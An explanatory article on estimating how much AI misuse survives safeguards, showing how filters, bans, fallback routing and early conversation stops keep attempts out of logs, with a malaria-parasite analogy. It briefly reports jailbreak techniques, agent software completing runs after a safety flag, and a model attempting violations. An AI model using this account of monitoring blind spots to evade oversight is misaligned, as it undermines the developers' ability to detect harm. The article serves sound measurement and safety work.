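# Estimating the remaining misuse of a deployed AI model when its safeguards remove attempts before they are logged

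## What a residual misuse rate measures and where the records come from

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to prevent harmful uses such as writing malware, running frauds or working towards a biological weapon. Their safeguards include filters that block requests, account bans, and the rerouting of suspect requests to a less capable model. The residual misuse rate is the amount of misuse that still succeeds despite these safeguards, per unit of use, such as per million sessions. Developers estimate it partly from logs of what users tried, but the safeguards also affect which attempts appear in those logs.

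Suppose a developer finds 200 attempts at misuse per million sessions in its logs, installs a new filter on incoming requests, and finds 80 per million the next month. Users may have given up after encountering the filter, in which case the developer has less misuse to worry about. Or they may have carried on as before, but the filter now discards many requests before the system saves them, or users have learned to phrase requests so that reviewers no longer recognise the misuse. In that case, there may be as much misuse as ever, and the developer can see less of it. The drop could also reflect a mix of these explanations.

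Safeguard counts can change for reasons unrelated to what users want. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5. In testing, this reduced fallbacks (flagged requests rerouted to a less capable model) by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company was removing false alarms on ordinary health and education questions, so the drop is not evidence that fewer people attempted misuse.

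Researchers have published little on how far safeguards distort the records that developers use to judge those safeguards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, lists minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations among the gaps in current practice. It also reports a workshop participant's related question about what happens to the monitoring of drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs or performance, when monitoring and intervention follow each other more closely.

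### From an intention to a record

A request starts as an intention, which leaves no record. If a user considers asking for help with malware, remembers being warned the last time, and closes the window, the logs will contain at most a short, ordinary session.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The system begins with an identity check, which makes it harder for a person with a banned account to open another. The developer might record the refused sign-up, but that record would contain no prompt, and so no evidence of what the person meant to ask.

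After gaining access, the user sends the request. An input classifier, a smaller automated system that sorts requests into allowed and disallowed, then checks it. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifier immediately rejects a harmful request and logs the incident. This is the first point at which the attempt itself can be recorded. Anthropic's biology filter instead passes the flagged request to another model, Opus 5, which answers in place of Fable 5.

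If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses. A refusal is ordinary text, so unless a classifier has also flagged the exchange, the stored conversation is the only record of it. An output classifier then checks the request and the answer together and, in the same design, also blocks and logs what it flags.

An attempt may still continue after one of these checks flags it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, OpenAI's screening for cybersecurity risk flagged 43 test runs of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In 25 of them, the agent software reconnected and completed the run. The screening also cut off some runs while letting identical ones proceed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a prompt that clears a filter must still draw something harmful from the model to succeed.

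The available records also depend on what the provider stores. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which other software uses to call its models, for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, but approved customers can exclude their content. Under zero data retention, the strictest arrangement, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. A monitoring system previewed in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) would give the company only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page for its most capable models, sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days but gives some eligible customers a temporary option of zero retention. Real-time classifiers still run on those customers' traffic, so a filter can stop an attempt without leaving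 a stored conversation.

Review may come days later, and some misuse can only be recognised then. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Automated systems assess the stored data. Approved staff can read a conversation only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, so human reviewers will mostly see what automated systems have already selected.

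Investigations produce another kind of record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are good evidence that the operations took place, but they don't give a rate because the investigators did not draw them at random from a known total.

### Estimating a rate from stored sessions

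The usual way to estimate a misuse rate from a large store of sessions is to draw a sample, label each session as misuse or not, and weight the results to represent the whole store. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where it has run daily for over a year. The system divides the number of views of content that violated a policy on a given day by all views that day. For a chat model, the rate can be the number of sessions containing misuse divided by all sessions.

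Because violations are rare, a plain random sample would contain hardly any. Pinterest therefore draws items with a high risk score more often and corrects for it afterwards. If a suspicious session is ten times as likely to enter the sample as an ordinary one, it counts for a tenth as much. Write *y* for a session's label (1 for misuse, 0 otherwise) and *p* for its probability of selection. Then:

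estimated rate = (sum of *y*/*p* over the sample) ÷ (sum of 1/*p* over the sample)

At Pinterest the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample six- to elevenfold, and the weighting kept the estimate honest.

The correction requires every item to have a known chance of selection above zero, which Dobi and colleagues ensure by adding a small constant to each weight. A session that the developer never stored has a chance of exactly zero, so no weight can correct for its absence. The confidence interval doesn't account for these missing sessions either. With 80 misuse sessions per million and an effective sample of a million sessions, Dobi and colleagues' approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 62 to 98 per million, which reflects only the random variation from sampling stored sessions. Labeling more sessions would narrow the interval but would not correct the error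 caused by the missing ones.

Even small labelling error rates can badly distort a misuse rate this low. If labellers catch a fraction *r* of true cases and wrongly flag a fraction *f* of harmless ones, the measured rate is *r* times the true rate plus *f* times the harmless share. When the true rate and *f* are both 0.1%, about half of all apparent violations are false. If the true rate is 80 per million, the same *f* adds about 1,000 false cases per million sessions, more than twelve for every real one. A developer that has estimated *r* and *f* on a checked sample can correct the measured rate, though only for the sessions it has on record, by subtracting *f* and dividing the result by *r* − *f*.

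Denominators also leave out some users and conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehave, not how often users do, but their sample has the same limitation. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and excluded API, Enterprise and employee traffic, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. They describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained. In a pilot with outside research groups, Anthropic drew samples of about 250,000 conversations each, with none from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Applying a misuse rate from such a sample to the excluded traffic assumes that misuse is about as common there.

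### Four estimands

Statisticians call the exact quantity that an estimate aims at its estimand. People who ask how much misuse remains may have any of these in mind:

1. Successful misuse now, with the safeguards working. This is the residual misuse rate.
2. The number of would-be attempts, meaning those that users would have made on this model had the safeguard not been there.
3. The chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards.
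4. The misuse to expect if the safeguards failed.

Published terms do not always follow these distinctions. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of guardrails for AI agents in businesses, defines "residual risk" as the share of risky runs that still end in a violation. This is a version of the third quantity and does not measure how often risky runs occur in real use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much attempts and outcomes can differ. In one test condition, the model Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases but completed them in 41%, because external controls stopped the rest. A count of completed harm would miss half of the attempts, whether they came from the model itself, as they did here, or from a malicious user.

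Suppose that, in the invented case, the 80 logged attempts per million sessions come from 250 would-be attempts. Users give up on 90 and make the other 160, of which 16 succeed. If they had also made the 90, 4 more would have succeeded, because users who give up early are less skilled. With the safeguards off, four in five attempts would succeed. The logs hold only half of the 160 attempts. They include 76 of the 144 failures but only 4 of the 16 successes, because a request that gets past the filter is also less likely to be flagged.

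| Per million sessions (invented figures) | True value | From logs of all 160 attempts made | From logs of 80 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful misuse now | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Would-be attempts | 250 | 160 | 80 |
| Chance that a would-be attempt gets past | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Misuse if the safeguards failed | 200 | 128 | 64 |

An attempt that a user never made did no harm, so logs that lack it can still give the right figure for current misuse. But they overstate the chance of getting past the safeguards, because the users who kept trying were better at it. They also understate how much misuse would follow if the safeguards failed, because they leave out users who had given up and would then have a reason to return. Attempts that users made but the developer did not record are a worse problem, because their absence also distorts the figure for current misuse. In this case, it makes the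 forecast for a safeguard failure too high.

Clymer and colleagues separate most of these quantities. They multiply the expected number of attempts (for them, campaigns of more than two weeks) by the chance of success and the damage per success, and adjust the chance for the time a user must spend evading safeguards. They then simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on any request. In their illustrative run, the risk crosses the developer's threshold after three months. But they assume that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts per year. A developer that took this number from its logs, after years of deterring people, would underestimate the attempts that follow a jailbreak, and the risk could cross the threshold in less than three months.

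### Blocked attempts, missing attempts and exposure

A blocked attempt at misuse counts in the logs as fully as a successful one if the system stores the request and a reviewer recognises it as misuse. An attempt is missing from the logs when a ban prevents the user from sending it, a warning persuades the user not to send it, or a filter rejects it and the system keeps nothing that anyone could label later.

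The share still made, *a*, is the fraction of would-be attempts that users still make on this model with the safeguard in place. In the invented case, users still make 160 of 250 attempts, so *a* is 0.64. An attempt that a user takes to another company's model counts as not made, even if it leads to harm there.

The recording fraction, *c*, is the fraction of attempts made that become logged attempts, here 80 out of 160, or 0.5. It covers both storage and recognition. For example, the developer might have stored 120 of the 160 attempts, and reviewers might have recognised 80 of those 120.

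Multiplying *a* by *c* gives the visible fraction, *v*, the share of would-be attempts that appear in the logs. Here it is 0.32. Before the new filter, *a* was 1 by definition. There were also 250 would-be attempts then, and 200 were logged, so *c* and *v* were both 0.8. Logged attempts therefore fell by 60%, while actual attempts fell by 36%.

These fractions can vary between users, depending on their exposure, which is how much of the safeguard they have met, for example the number of earlier blocks or warnings. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to use more cautious refusals for users flagged as potentially high risk. A newcomer might go ahead with nine in ten would-be attempts, and someone with several earlier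 blocks with only three in ten. People who attempt a lot of misuse also tend to meet the safeguards most often, so the logs can be least complete for the users who matter most. Malaria researchers face a similar problem, because fever kills some of the parasites they are trying to count.

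## How fever hides the malaria parasites that researchers count

Malaria parasites live in the blood, and fever is the most typical symptom of the disease. Where malaria is very common, though, many children carry parasites without falling ill, because earlier infections have left them partly immune. If one of these children gets a fever from influenza, a blood test will show parasites that did not cause it. Doctors often cannot tell which infection caused a particular child's fever.

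Researchers can still estimate, for a group, the share of fevers that would not have occurred without malaria, which is called the malaria attributable fever fraction. If a district has 200 fevers in a month and 80 would not have occurred without malaria, the fraction is 0.4. Lee and Small (2016), in *Estimating the Malaria Attributable Fever Fraction*, showed that the usual estimates of this fraction can be far too low, partly because fever kills some of the parasites before anyone takes a blood sample.

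Multiplying the fraction by how common fevers are gives the burden of malarial fever, which health officials can track over time to see whether a control programme works. How large a trial must be also depends on the fraction. In Lee and Small's example, a one-year trial tests a treatment that halves malarial fevers among children who average ten fevers a year. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the trial needs about 800 participants if the fraction is 0.5 and about 2,500 if it is 0.3.

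### Defining and estimating the fraction

Lee and Small define the fraction by comparing what happened to each child with what would have happened if an intervention had removed the parasites and changed nothing else. Write *Y* for whether the child has a fever (1 for yes, 0 for no) and *Y*₀ for whether the child would have had one without the parasites. Then:

attributable fraction = probability that *Y*₀ = 0, among children with *Y* = 1

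A child may have enough parasites to cause a fever and also a case of influenza that would have caused one anyway. That fever doesn't count as attributable to malaria, because removing the parasites would not have prevented it.

Nobody can observe *Y*₀, so any estimate needs assumptions. Lee and Small assume that more parasites never make a fever less likely, and that malaria cannot cause a fever in a child who has no parasites. They also assume that malaria and other infections cause fevers independently, and that either one is enough to cause a fever.

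Parasite counts then supply the evidence, through a comparison of children with and without a fever. Let *F* be the share of children with a fever whose blood shows parasites, and *N* the same share among children without a fever. Let *R* be the relative risk: the chance of a fever among children with parasites, divided by the chance among children with none. Researchers commonly use two estimators:

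relative-risk estimate = *F* × (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

odds-ratio estimate = (*F* − *N*) ÷ (1 − *N*)

In the relative-risk estimate, (*R* − 1) ÷ *R* is the share of fevers in children with parasites that are excess. If these children have fevers twice as often as other children, *R* is 2 and half of their fevers are excess. Multiplying by *F* converts this to a share of all fevers.

The odds-ratio estimate uses children without a fever to work out how many children with non-malarial fevers would carry parasites anyway. In an invented group of 100 fevers, malaria causes 50 and something else causes the other 50, in a place where 60% of children without a fever carry parasites. All 50 children with malarial fevers have parasites, and so do 30 of the other 50. *F* is therefore 0.8, *N* is 0.6, and the estimate is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, which is the true share of fevers caused by malaria.

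The two formulas estimate slightly different quantities. Lee and Small prove that the odds-ratio formula gives the share of fevers in which malaria alone would have been enough, including those the child would have had anyway. If *m* is this share and *w* is the share of all children who have a fever, the attributable fraction is *m*(1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *wm*). When 7% of children have a fever and *m* is 0.5, the attributable fraction is 0.48.

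Both formulas also require that fevers from causes other than malaria do not change the parasite count, and that the laboratory measures the count without error. Lee and Small consider this implausible.

### How a fever lowers the count

Lee and Small cite laboratory estimates that a fever of 38.8°C kills 50% of malaria parasites and a fever of 40°C kills 92%. A child with a symptomless malaria infection who then catches influenza may have lost half the parasites to the fever by the time a nurse takes blood.

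Suppose this loss makes the parasites undetectable in 10 of the invented group's 30 carriers whose fevers had another cause. *F* falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even though malaria still causes half of the fevers.

Killing half of a child's parasites can make a blood film look clear because the count covers so little blood. In the Tanzanian study that Lee and Small reanalysed, laboratory staff usually counted parasites until they had passed 200 white blood cells, the number in about a fortieth of a microlitre. A child with 40 parasites per microlitre has on average one parasite in that amount. If parasites are spread at random through the blood, the count will be zero 37% of the time for that child, and 61% of the time for a child with 20 per microlitre.

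The length of a fever matters as well as its height. In *Temperature Dependence of Plasmodium falciparum Erythrocytic Stage Development*, Singhaboot, Keayarsa and colleagues (2019) grew the deadliest malaria species at several temperatures. Over 48 hours, its numbers rose 9.1-fold at the normal 37°C and 4.1-fold at 39°C, but fell to 0.4 of the starting level at 40°C. Two hours of heat followed by a return to normal temperature reduced growth less. The parasites still multiplied 7.0-fold after 39°C and 4.1-fold after 40°C, compared with 8.8-fold without heat, and with only three cultures per condition, neither two-hour reduction was statistically significant. A 50% loss can therefore mean that a culture keeps growing, as it did over 48 hours at 39°C, but ends up with about half the parasites it would otherwise have had.

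Fever may also hide parasites that it doesn't kill. Red blood cells that contain mature parasites stick to the walls of blood vessels, where a blood sample misses them. According to *The parasite clearance curve*, fever may speed this up, which can make the count drop abruptly. *Physiological febrile heat stress increases cytoadhesion through increased protein trafficking* reports experiments in which heat that mimicked patients' fevers made more of the infected cells sticky but left the parasites viable.

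Evidence also comes from patients, but it does not isolate the effect of heat. The review *The Roles of Type I Interferon in Co-infections* describes Kenyan children who had both malaria and an infection with Gram-negative bacteria, a broad class that includes *Salmonella*. Their median parasite count was a fifth of that in children with malaria alone. They also had higher levels of several immune signalling molecules, which may suppress parasites at any temperature. If so, a correction based only on the laboratory figures for heat will be too small.

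### Three densities and a correction

To separate these effects, Lee and Small distinguish three parasite densities for each child. They take the idea behind the first from *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Malaria Vaccine*, by Small, Cheng and Ten Have.

- The density without the other infection is what the child would have had if no other infection had been strong enough to cause a fever.
- The current density is what is in the blood when the nurse takes the sample.
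- The observed density is what the laboratory reports.

The factor β is the fraction of parasites that survive a fever, so 80% killing means a β of 0.2. For a child whose fever has only a non-malarial cause, the current parasite density is β times what it would be without the other infection. For everyone else, the two densities are equal. Malarial fevers also kill parasites, but Lee and Small treat that as part of the normal course of malaria and don't correct for it.

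The observed parasite density differs from the current density because of measurement error. The blood sample is so small that chance affects how many parasites it contains. Staining can wash parasites away, and microscopists can miss them. White blood cell counts also vary between people, which makes the conversion from a count to a density less accurate.

Lee and Small's corrected method works backwards from the reported counts to the fraction. It requires the researcher to supply β and a model of the measurement error. The steps are:

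1. Separate the children with a fever from those without one, and estimate *w*, the share with a fever.
2. Describe two unknown distributions of parasite density with flexible curves. The background distribution is for children whose malaria is too mild to cause a fever, and the malarial distribution is for children whose malaria is severe enough. Every child without a fever belongs to the background distribution.
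3. Multiply the densities in the background distribution by β. This gives the densities to expect in children whose fevers have another cause. If 10% of children would have had 1,000 parasites per microlitre and β is 0.5, then 10% of this group will have 500.
4. Treat the children with a fever as a mixture, with a share *m* from the malarial distribution and the rest from the reduced background distribution.
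5. Apply the measurement error model, which gives the probability of each count the laboratory might report.
6. Find the curves and the value of *m* that make the actual counts most probable, then convert *m* into the attributable fraction.

The third step assumes that malaria and other infections occur independently. If they don't, children without fever would be a poor guide to the parasites that children with influenza would otherwise have carried.

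### Testing the methods on simulated data

Lee and Small tested four existing methods on artificial data they generated with a true fraction of 0.5. Three of the methods model how the chance of a fever changes with parasite density. The fourth, a mixture model, splits the children with a fever into two groups but does not account for fever killing parasites. The table gives the average estimates for samples of 500 children in an area where most children carry parasites.

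| Existing method (true value 0.5) | No killing or measurement error | Measurement error only | Measurement error and 50% killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Logistic regression with a power term | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Smoothed curve | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mixture model | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

With 80% killing, estimates from the three existing methods that Lee and Small tested averaged only about 0.12 to 0.14. The corrected method stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, even when the true distributions did not belong to the family of curves it assumed. But it was less precise. With 500 children and no killing, its estimates varied about one and a half times as much from sample to sample as the mixture model's.

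The bias was far smaller where few children carried parasites, because fever cannot remove parasites from children who have none. When 80% of the children without malarial fever had no parasites, the existing methods gave estimates of 0.44 to 0.46 even with fever killing 80% of parasites.

In all these runs, the corrected method used the true value of β. The simulations therefore show that it can correct for a loss of known size, but a researcher with real blood films has to get β from another source.

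### The Kilombero blood films

Lee and Small then analysed 1,996 blood films collected between June 1989 and May 1991 from 426 children under six in two villages in Kilombero, Tanzania. They treated each film as if it came from a different child, because repeat films had hardly affected the result in an earlier analysis.

Microscopists found no parasites in 16 of the 137 films from children with a fever, or 11.7%. They found none in 160 of the 1,858 films from children without a fever, or 8.6% (the published table leaves out one film). Under the standard assumptions, children with a fever should be less likely to have a film without parasites, since some of them are ill with malaria. With these counts, the odds-ratio formula gives about −0.36 for the fraction of fevers caused by malaria, which is impossible.

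These counts alone are weak evidence that fever kills parasites. At the rate found in children without a fever, about 12 of the 137 films would have been clear, and chance could easily account for four more. But Lee and Small also found that the probability of a fever did not rise steadily with parasite density, as it should if more parasites never make a fever less likely. The researchers who first analysed the films had noticed the same pattern in many other datasets and thought that non-malarial fevers were suppressing light infections.

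The four existing methods use the full range of densities, so they avoid a negative result, and they put the fraction at 0.18 to 0.20. The corrected method's answer depends heavily on the assumed killing:

| Parasites killed | Sampling error only | Microscopist error added | Varying white-cell counts also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
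| 80% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The choice of error model affects the estimate much less than the assumed share of parasites that fever kills. Under the simplest error model, malaria accounts for about 27 of the 137 fevers if fever kills no parasites and about 110 if it kills 95% of them.

Lee and Small use the children's temperatures to narrow this range. Nine in ten fevers were no higher than 38.7°C, and the laboratory estimate was that 38.8°C kills 50% of parasites, so they treat 50% as the upper limit on killing. Under the simplest error model, the fraction then lies between 0.20 and 0.30. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so the range left by uncertainty about killing is roughly two standard errors wide.

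The limit is reasonable for the direct effect of heat, and Singhaboot and colleagues' two-hour experiments suggest that a brief fever may have a smaller effect. The limit is less reliable for the total loss, because a temperature taken at one visit can miss an earlier peak, and because it leaves out parasites that stick to vessel walls or that the immune response suppresses in other ways.

Lee and Small (2019) later published the study in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, with the same method and main conclusion. Newer estimates of the fraction have not always adopted the correction. Tian, Liang and Li (2025), in *Maximum multinomial likelihood estimation in compound mixture model with application to malaria*, analysed other data from Kilombero, on infants aged six to nine months. They compared 264 observations from the wet season with 144 from the dry season, when malaria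 is rare. Their estimator uses the data more efficiently than a simpler alternative, but it has no term for parasites lost to fever, so its estimates could be wrong if non-malarial fevers are more common in one season than in the other.

Martin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating malaria attributable fraction using quantitative PCR in a longitudinal cohort*, followed 659 people in eastern Uganda for up to three years. They attributed to malaria 58% of fevers in people with detectable parasites, so the figure is not comparable with the one for Kilombero. Their genetic test can detect one parasite in 20 microlitres of blood, far fewer than a microscopist can. This greatly reduces the number of missed infections, but the test can't count parasites that a fever has already killed, and the researchers did not correct for them.

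### From parasites to misuse attempts

A safeguard can remove some misuse attempts before anyone counts them, much as influenza does with malaria parasites. The comparison below is only an analogy, because Lee and Small do not discuss AI.

| Malaria study | Misuse logs |
|---|---|
| Density without the other infection | Would-be attempts |
| Fever with another cause | Safeguard |
| Height and length of the fever | Exposure |
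| Surviving fraction, β | Share still made, *a* |
| Current density | Attempts actually made |
| Measurement error | Attempts not stored or not recognised, which lower the recording fraction, *c* |
| Observed density | Logged attempts |
| Children without a fever | Users the safeguard has not affected |

In the invented case from the previous section, a developer that knew *c* was 0.5 could divide its 80 logged attempts by 0.5 to get the 160 that users made. To calculate the 250 would-be attempts, it would also need *a*, just as Lee and Small needed β. Better classifiers, like the more sensitive test in Uganda, can raise *c* but can't detect attempts that users never made.

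The reversal in the Kilombero films could also appear in misuse logs. In another invented example, suppose that without a safeguard each newcomer would make 2 attempts a month and each user with several earlier blocks would make 5. If, as before, newcomers still make nine in ten of their attempts and often-blocked users make three in ten of theirs, even perfect logs will show 1.8 attempts a month per newcomer and 1.5 per often-blocked user, so the group more inclined to misuse the model would look safer.

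A developer that does not know the true value of *a* can also recalculate its result for a range of values, as Lee and Small did with β. But the malaria researchers had several advantages that a developer lacks.

The effect of fever on malaria parasites is fairly stable. *Essential role for PfHSP40 in asexual replication and thermotolerance of malaria parasites* describes how the parasites have evolved to tolerate their hosts' fevers, but evolution is slow enough that Lee and Small could apply a laboratory result published in 2001 to blood taken around 1990. By contrast, an AI user whose request is blocked can rephrase it within a minute, open another account or tell other people what worked. Last month's values of *a* and *c* may then no longer hold.

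Biologists can also measure directly how many parasites heat kills, by dividing a culture, heating one part and comparing the counts. To learn how many attempts a safeguard deters, however, a developer would have to vary what real users encounter, and removing the safeguard for some of them could let harmful requests through.

The malaria study could also use children without a fever as a comparison group. Whether a child catches influenza has little to do with how many malaria parasites the child carries, so the counts from these children show roughly what the feverish children would have carried without the fever. Lee and Small allowed for a modest dependence between the two and found that their estimates changed only slightly. With misuse the dependence is much stronger, because users are blocked mostly for attempting misuse. Users who have never been blocked mostly have no harmful intentions,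 so their behavior is weak evidence of what the blocked users would have done. Some may also have given up on misuse after reading about bans, in which case the safeguard has affected them too.

Finally, when fever kills parasites, it distorts the count of the suspected cause but not the count of fevers. Kilombero had 137 recorded fevers whatever the value of β, so malaria could have caused at most 137. Misuse logs, by contrast, omit some of the attempts that the developer wants to count. Eighty logged attempts could come from 250 would-be attempts if the visible fraction is 0.32, or from 8,000 if it is 0.01, and the logs set no upper limit.

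## How safeguards keep attempts out of the logs

In the invented case, the logs held 80 of 250 would-be attempts. Safeguards can keep the others out of the logs in two ways, and many safeguards do both. A ban that keeps someone away lowers *a*, the share of would-be attempts still made. Deleting a conversation before anyone reviews it lowers *c*, the recording fraction.

### Identity checks and bans

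By April 2026 Anthropic had begun asking some Claude users for a passport or other government ID and a live selfie. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse. Anthropic may still ban users after verification for reasons such as repeated violations of its usage policy.

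The developer then has a record of the conversations that led to the identity check, the result of the check and any ban, but no later prompts. Someone who closes the page when asked for a passport may have been planning a fraud, or may not want to give a passport to a chatbot company, and the record is the same in either case.

If a banned user stays away, *a* falls. If the user returns under a new account, the attempts resume and *a* recovers, but the count of earlier blocks restarts from zero. Suppose a developer bans 40 users who each make 5 attempts a month, and all 40 return under new accounts. They join 360 genuine newcomers who each make 1.8 attempts a month, which raises the average for new accounts to about 2.1. In the logs, the bans appear to have stopped all 40 users and newcomers appear to make slightly more attempts than before, although everyone is making attempts at the same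 rate.

A new account can also make misuse harder to recognise. Anthropic's safeguards for the model Opus 5 use account trust signals, and a new account has no past violations to make a borderline request look suspicious. In that case *c* falls even though *a* has recovered. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse also involves credentials stolen from business customers. The developer may store all of these attempts under the name of a company that had no part in them.

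### Blocking and fallback on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, with extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains what happens to a request, both on Fable 5 and on its successors 5.1 and 5.2:

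1. Classifiers check every request, along with everything else the model reads, such as files, web search results and stored memories.
2. If they flag offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, the request goes to the less capable model Opus 4.8. If they flag biology, chemistry or certain work on building frontier language models, it goes to Opus 5.
3. If they flag an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, they block it outright and no other model answers.
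4. In Anthropic's apps, a notice tells the user about a switch, and the conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user changes it back.
5. The Opus model has its own safeguards, which may block the request again.

Customers who use the API must set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, they receive only a refusal.

A flag from these classifiers is weak evidence of misuse, because Anthropic deliberately made them broad and a document that the user didn't write can trigger them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. If the other sessions made up a full 5%, there would be 50,000 per million, over 300 times the 160 attempts in the invented case, and reviewers would still have to find the misuse among those sessions.

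Safeguards can monitor some requests without blocking them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic classifies cybersecurity prompts to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block them. Monitoring that the user doesn't notice can raise *c* without lowering *a*.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, so reviewers normally have time to examine a blocked request, and the flag may help them find it. Blocking the first request in a conversation therefore need not lower either fraction. But it can lower *a* for the rest of the conversation, because requests that the user would have made on Fable 5 now go to Opus.

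When a request is switched to another model, any success counts in that model's record. Suppose users make 100 attempts on Fable 5. The classifiers send 90 to Opus, where 9 succeed, and let 10 through, of which 4 succeed. The success rate is 40% among the requests that Fable 5 answered, 4% if every rerouted request counts as a failure, and 13% if Opus's successes count as well. The 13% figure is the best guide to how often people get harmful help from the service as a whole, but it treats all successes alike even though Opus is the less capable model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests where the classifiers triggered.

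Testers have had the same difficulty with harmless questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. On graduate-level science questions, the model got 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. How refusals are counted matters most in the subjects that the classifiers cover, which are also the ones where a developer most needs to measure misuse.

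Analysts can easily miss a switch from Fable 5 to Opus. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), each API response names the model that answered, which may not be the one the customer requested. A marker usually shows where a switch happened, but later turns in the conversation go straight to Opus without one. If a ten-turn conversation switches on the first turn, it will contain ten answers from Opus and one marker. A separate usage record identifies the model for every turn. When several AI agents work on one job, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to Opus, so Fable 5 may still do most of the work on a job that includes a fallback.

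Refusals can also be ambiguous, because the customer receives the same status whether a classifier blocked the exchange or the model itself declined, and the field that distinguishes the two can be empty. Anthropic's internal logs may be more complete, but even there, counts of switches or refusals don't measure attempts at misuse.

### Conversations that end before their purpose is clear

OpenAI notes that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone looks at several interactions together. If a filter stops a conversation early, the user never sends the later messages that would have revealed its purpose. Even a complete log may then contain only a few technical questions followed by a block, which a careful reviewer could reasonably label harmless.

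The loss can be large even if the filter rarely stops any single message. Write *s* for the chance that the filter stops the conversation at a given message, and *k* for the message at which the purpose becomes clear. If *s* stays constant and users don't start again, then:

share of conversations that reviewers can recognise = (1 − *s*)^(*k* − 1)

Suppose 100 users begin conversations that would become recognisable misuse at the fifth message. With *s* at 0.2, 41 conversations get that far. If the developer doubles *s* to 0.4, only 13 do. Logged misuse falls by about two-thirds, although just as many people are trying. Here *a* is still 1, and *c* has dropped from 0.41 to 0.13.

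The longer a project takes to reveal its purpose, the more likely safeguards are to stop it before reviewers can recognise it in the logs. With *s* at 0.2, reviewers can recognise 80% of projects whose purpose becomes clear at the second message, but only 13% of those whose purpose becomes clear at the tenth. If serious misuse takes more steps than casual misuse, the logs will make misuse look less serious than it is.

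Early stopping also inflates the measured success rate. If 8 of the 41 recognisable conversations succeed, the logs give a rate of about 20%, but only 8 of the 100 users succeeded. The count of successes is still right if the stopped conversations gave no useful help. Some may have helped, because a classifier can interrupt an answer after the user has read part of it.

A developer could count every block as misuse instead, but with filters as broad as Fable 5's, that count would include many innocent people. Fallback causes less of this loss than an outright block. The conversation continues on Opus, so its purpose may still become clear, and Bricken and colleagues say that the record keeps any partial answer. The problem remains for API customers who haven't set up a fallback, for app users who have turned off automatic switching, and for requests that Anthropic blocks without a fallback.

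### Users who give up, reword or go elsewhere

Safeguards can also change what people do next. Some give up (deterrence), and others try the same thing on another model (displacement). The available evidence is indirect, and there is no known measurement of either effect from real misuse logs, though one may exist.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), which deals with emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops. These reactions have opposite effects on the number of logged attempts, and the finding doesn't show how common each would be among people attempting misuse.

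Record-keeping can deter people from using a model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days. The foundation had no harmful aim, and someone planning a crime would have at least as much reason to avoid a model whose developer keeps records, but we can't tell from one case how many do.

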